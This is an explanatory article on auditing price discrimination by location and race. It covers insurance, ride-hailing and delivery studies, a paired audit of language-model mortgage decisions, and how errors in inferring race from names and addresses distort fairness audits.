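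The federation does not claim to have proved that race causes the remaining gap, and it asks insurers to say what else does. CNHI reports some possible explanations. Old redlining may persist in modern rating models, or insurers may offer low prices in rich areas where they hope to sell other policies. Joe LaBriola, a University of Michigan researcher, suggested that fewer companies may compete in some Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. None of these is a difference in risk, so a metric based on expected claims would give them no weight. A regulator would need to know which explanation is right to fix the gap, although an auditor can establish that it exists without knowing this.

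The federation wants states to ban pricing by ZIP code or anything smaller, and wants insurers to publish data on individual policies, as mortgage lenders already do for loan applications. The insurers' association replied that a ban would make lower-risk homeowners subsidise higher-risk ones. It seems sensible to ask for the data first, because they would help to show how large that subsidy would be. Washington, where premiums were 18% higher in Hispanic ZIP codes, is already studying how credit history and other rating factors affect different racial groups, with a report due next summer.

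### Earlier audits of cars, rides and deliveries

Julia Angwin and colleagues at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica did a similar study of car insurance in *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas With the Same Risk* (2017). They compared quotes in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas with the average amount insurers paid out in each ZIP code. Some major insurers charged as much as 30% more in mostly minority ZIP codes than in other places with similar accident costs.

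The auditors set themselves a demanding test, because controlling for local claims already treats any part of the price that comes from a district's racial mix as justified. The Insurance Information Institute disputed the findings and replied that insurers do not collect information about customers' race, but that does not answer a complaint about location. A better reply is that the payouts were averages across many insurers, and one company's customers in a ZIP code may cost more to insure than another's. Outsiders cannot check this without each company's own claims data.

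The District of Columbia's insurance regulator has since examined car insurance with a different method, inferring drivers' race from their names and addresses. Cornelissen and colleagues see some similarities between the regulator's findings and their own.

Ride-hailing fares are harder to compare because no two trips are the same. Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan's *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (2021) analysed about 100 million trips in Chicago and found higher fares per mile in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents and more poverty.

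Fare per mile is a crude basis for comparing neighbourhoods. Suppose a company charges everyone $3 plus $1.50 a mile. A two-mile trip costs $6, or $3.00 a mile, and a ten-mile trip costs $18, or $1.80 a mile. If people in one neighbourhood take shorter trips, they will pay more per mile even though the formula ignores location. An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing trips of the same length at the same time of day. Controlling for the number of available drivers is more questionable. Fares may be high because few drivers are nearby, but if drivers avoid an area because of who lives there, controlling for their absence would remove the effect of their prejudice from the comparison. Chicago publishes its trip records, so researchers can compare fares with and without this control.

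Some services are not available at every address. In Bloomberg's *Amazon Doesn't Consider the Race of Its Customers. Should It?* (2016), David Ingold and Spencer Soper mapped where Amazon offered same-day delivery. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an eligible area. Amazon said it considered factors such as the distance to a warehouse and the number of nearby subscribers to Prime, its membership scheme.

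In Boston, Amazon delivered to the neighbourhoods surrounding Roxbury, which is mainly Black, but not to Roxbury itself. Distance can't explain why Amazon left out an area in the middle of those it served. The number of Prime members might, but controlling for membership raises the same problem as controlling for available drivers, since fewer people will join a scheme that won't deliver to them quickly. Amazon soon extended the service to Roxbury, and to excluded parts of Chicago and New York.

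The dispute resumed in December 2024, when the District of Columbia's attorney general sued Amazon. He alleged that since 2022 the company had secretly stopped using its own fastest delivery service in two mainly Black ZIP codes, while still charging residents the full price of Prime. Amazon replied that it had acted to protect its drivers. The two sides disagree about whether danger to drivers makes these ZIP codes relevantly different, and whether Amazon should have told its customers.

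### Sending a language model the same file twice

Paired audits suit language models because an auditor can submit the same case thousands of times at little cost. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen and colleagues gave models real mortgage applications after changing the applicant's race and credit score. On average, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants' to be equally likely to be recommended for approval. Instructing the models to avoid bias greatly reduced the gap. Developers have since replaced those models, so the number is mainly of historical interest, but the audit design still works.

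Bowen and colleagues stated each applicant's race explicitly. A test of location would change only the address and must allow for any difference that risk justifies. The two mortgage applicants from the two-district population were a distance of 0.04 apart when a regulator counted only the lender's extra expected loss in North, so their chances of approval may differ by at most 4 percentage points.

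Suppose an auditor sends the file 1,000 times with an address in South and 1,000 times with one in North, and the model recommends approval 70% and 62% of the time. The gap is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 4.1 points, so the true gap is probably between 3.9 and 12.1 points. The auditor can rule out equal treatment, but not a gap of 4 points, which the metric allows. An auditor who tested only whether the gap differed from zero would have reported a violation too early. If the file were sent 2,000 times with each address and the percentages stayed the same, the range would be 5.1 to 10.9 points, and the auditor could report a violation.

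To help interpret the result, the auditor can also compare pairs of addresses in the same district, which shows how much the answer changes for trivial reasons such as a street's name. Another test is to state the same fall in house prices in both files, so that the model doesn't have to infer it from the address. If the northern applicant still does worse, house prices are no longer a good explanation.

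The auditor should also test many kinds of applicant and look at each pair's results before averaging them. A model that favours South for poor applicants and North for rich ones might show no gap on average, even though location affects its decisions for both poor and rich applicants.

### Guessing race from a name and an address

An auditor comparing racial groups needs to know each customer's race. American mortgage lenders must collect and report applicants' race, but federal rules generally forbid creditors to ask for it on other loans, so auditors often infer it.

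The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sources of census data. The first gives the chance that someone with surname *s* belongs to group *r*. The second gives the share of each group that lives in place *g*. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)

The sum in the bottom line runs over all the groups, so that the chances add up to 1.

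Take a surname in the two-district population that belongs to As 30% of the time and to Bs 70% of the time. For someone who lives in South, the chance of being an A is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

Someone in North with the same surname has a 10% chance of being in group A. An auditor who picks the more likely group would label the first person A and the second B because their addresses differ.

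A later version of the method adds first names. Both versions assume that, within a racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* points out that this assumption fails whenever relatives with the same surname live near each other. Federal agencies relied on inferred race in a series of car loan cases that began in 2013, when they ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million. Critics doubted that guesses about race could support penalties of that size.

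The March 2026 paper measures the damage with data on 1.85 million voters in 100 ZIP codes in North Carolina, where voters report their own race. The researchers assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a person of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. All the premiums assumed the same other details, including a clean driving record and a 2017 Honda Accord. The researchers then inferred each voter's race from name and address and compared the result with the race the voter had reported.

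The method correctly labelled 81% of voters overall, but 91% of white voters and only 65% of Black voters. It labelled almost a third of Black voters as white. The paper reports a higher figure for Black voters, 73.9%, but that is the share of people labelled Black who are Black. An auditor also needs to know how many Black people the method misses.

In their first experiment, the researchers gave every voter the average premium of the group they had reported. They then sorted voters by inferred race and compared the averages again. This isolates the effect of mixing people from different groups under one label. Finally, they compared the actual premiums by inferred race, as an auditor would:

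| Extra monthly premium compared with white voters | Reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Mislabelling by itself reduces every gap. Some white voters, who pay less on average, are labelled Black, which lowers the Black average, and some Black voters are labelled white, which raises the white average. The paper proves that this always reduces the variation between groups if the errors balance, meaning that as many people move from one label to another as move back. In North Carolina the errors didn't balance very well, since the method labelled about 140,000 Black voters as white and 82,000 white voters as Black, but the gaps still shrank.

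But when the researchers used actual premiums, the estimated gap for Black voters was 29% larger than the true gap, and 31% larger after they controlled for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment. With those controls, the estimated gaps for Hispanic and Asian voters were almost correct.

The overestimate arises because the errors depend on where people live. Black voters in mostly white areas are more likely to be labelled white, and white voters in mostly Black areas are more likely to be labelled Black. Inferred race and the premium therefore both depend partly on a person's neighbourhood.

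Suppose two auditors measure the gap between groups A and B for the car insurer in the two-district population, where the true gap is $16.80. Each auditor's labels are wrong for 20% of each group, so both could truthfully report 80% accuracy. The first auditor's errors are random within each group, and the measured gap is only $10.08. The second auditor labels everyone in South as A and everyone in North as B, and the measured gap is $28 because these labels compare the two districts.

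The second experiment tested this explanation across the 100 ZIP codes. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond the number predicted by the overall racial mix, the method labelled about 122 more people as Black, so it overstated the Black share of such places. (The paper's formula has the opposite sign, but only this reading agrees with its totals.) Some labelling errors remained after the researchers controlled for racial mix, income, poverty and unemployment. These errors were correlated with the part of premiums that reported race did not explain, so the usual neighbourhood controls do not remove the problem.

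An auditor who finds a gap using inferred race therefore can't assume that the true gap is at least as large, and one who finds no gap can't conclude that there is none. The paper recommends treating such results as a reason to investigate further. It also discusses an alternative in which a trusted third party holds people's reported race and runs the comparison without telling the insurer anyone's answer. In a paired audit, the auditor doesn't need to infer race, because the applicants are invented and the census gives the racial mix of each neighbourhood.
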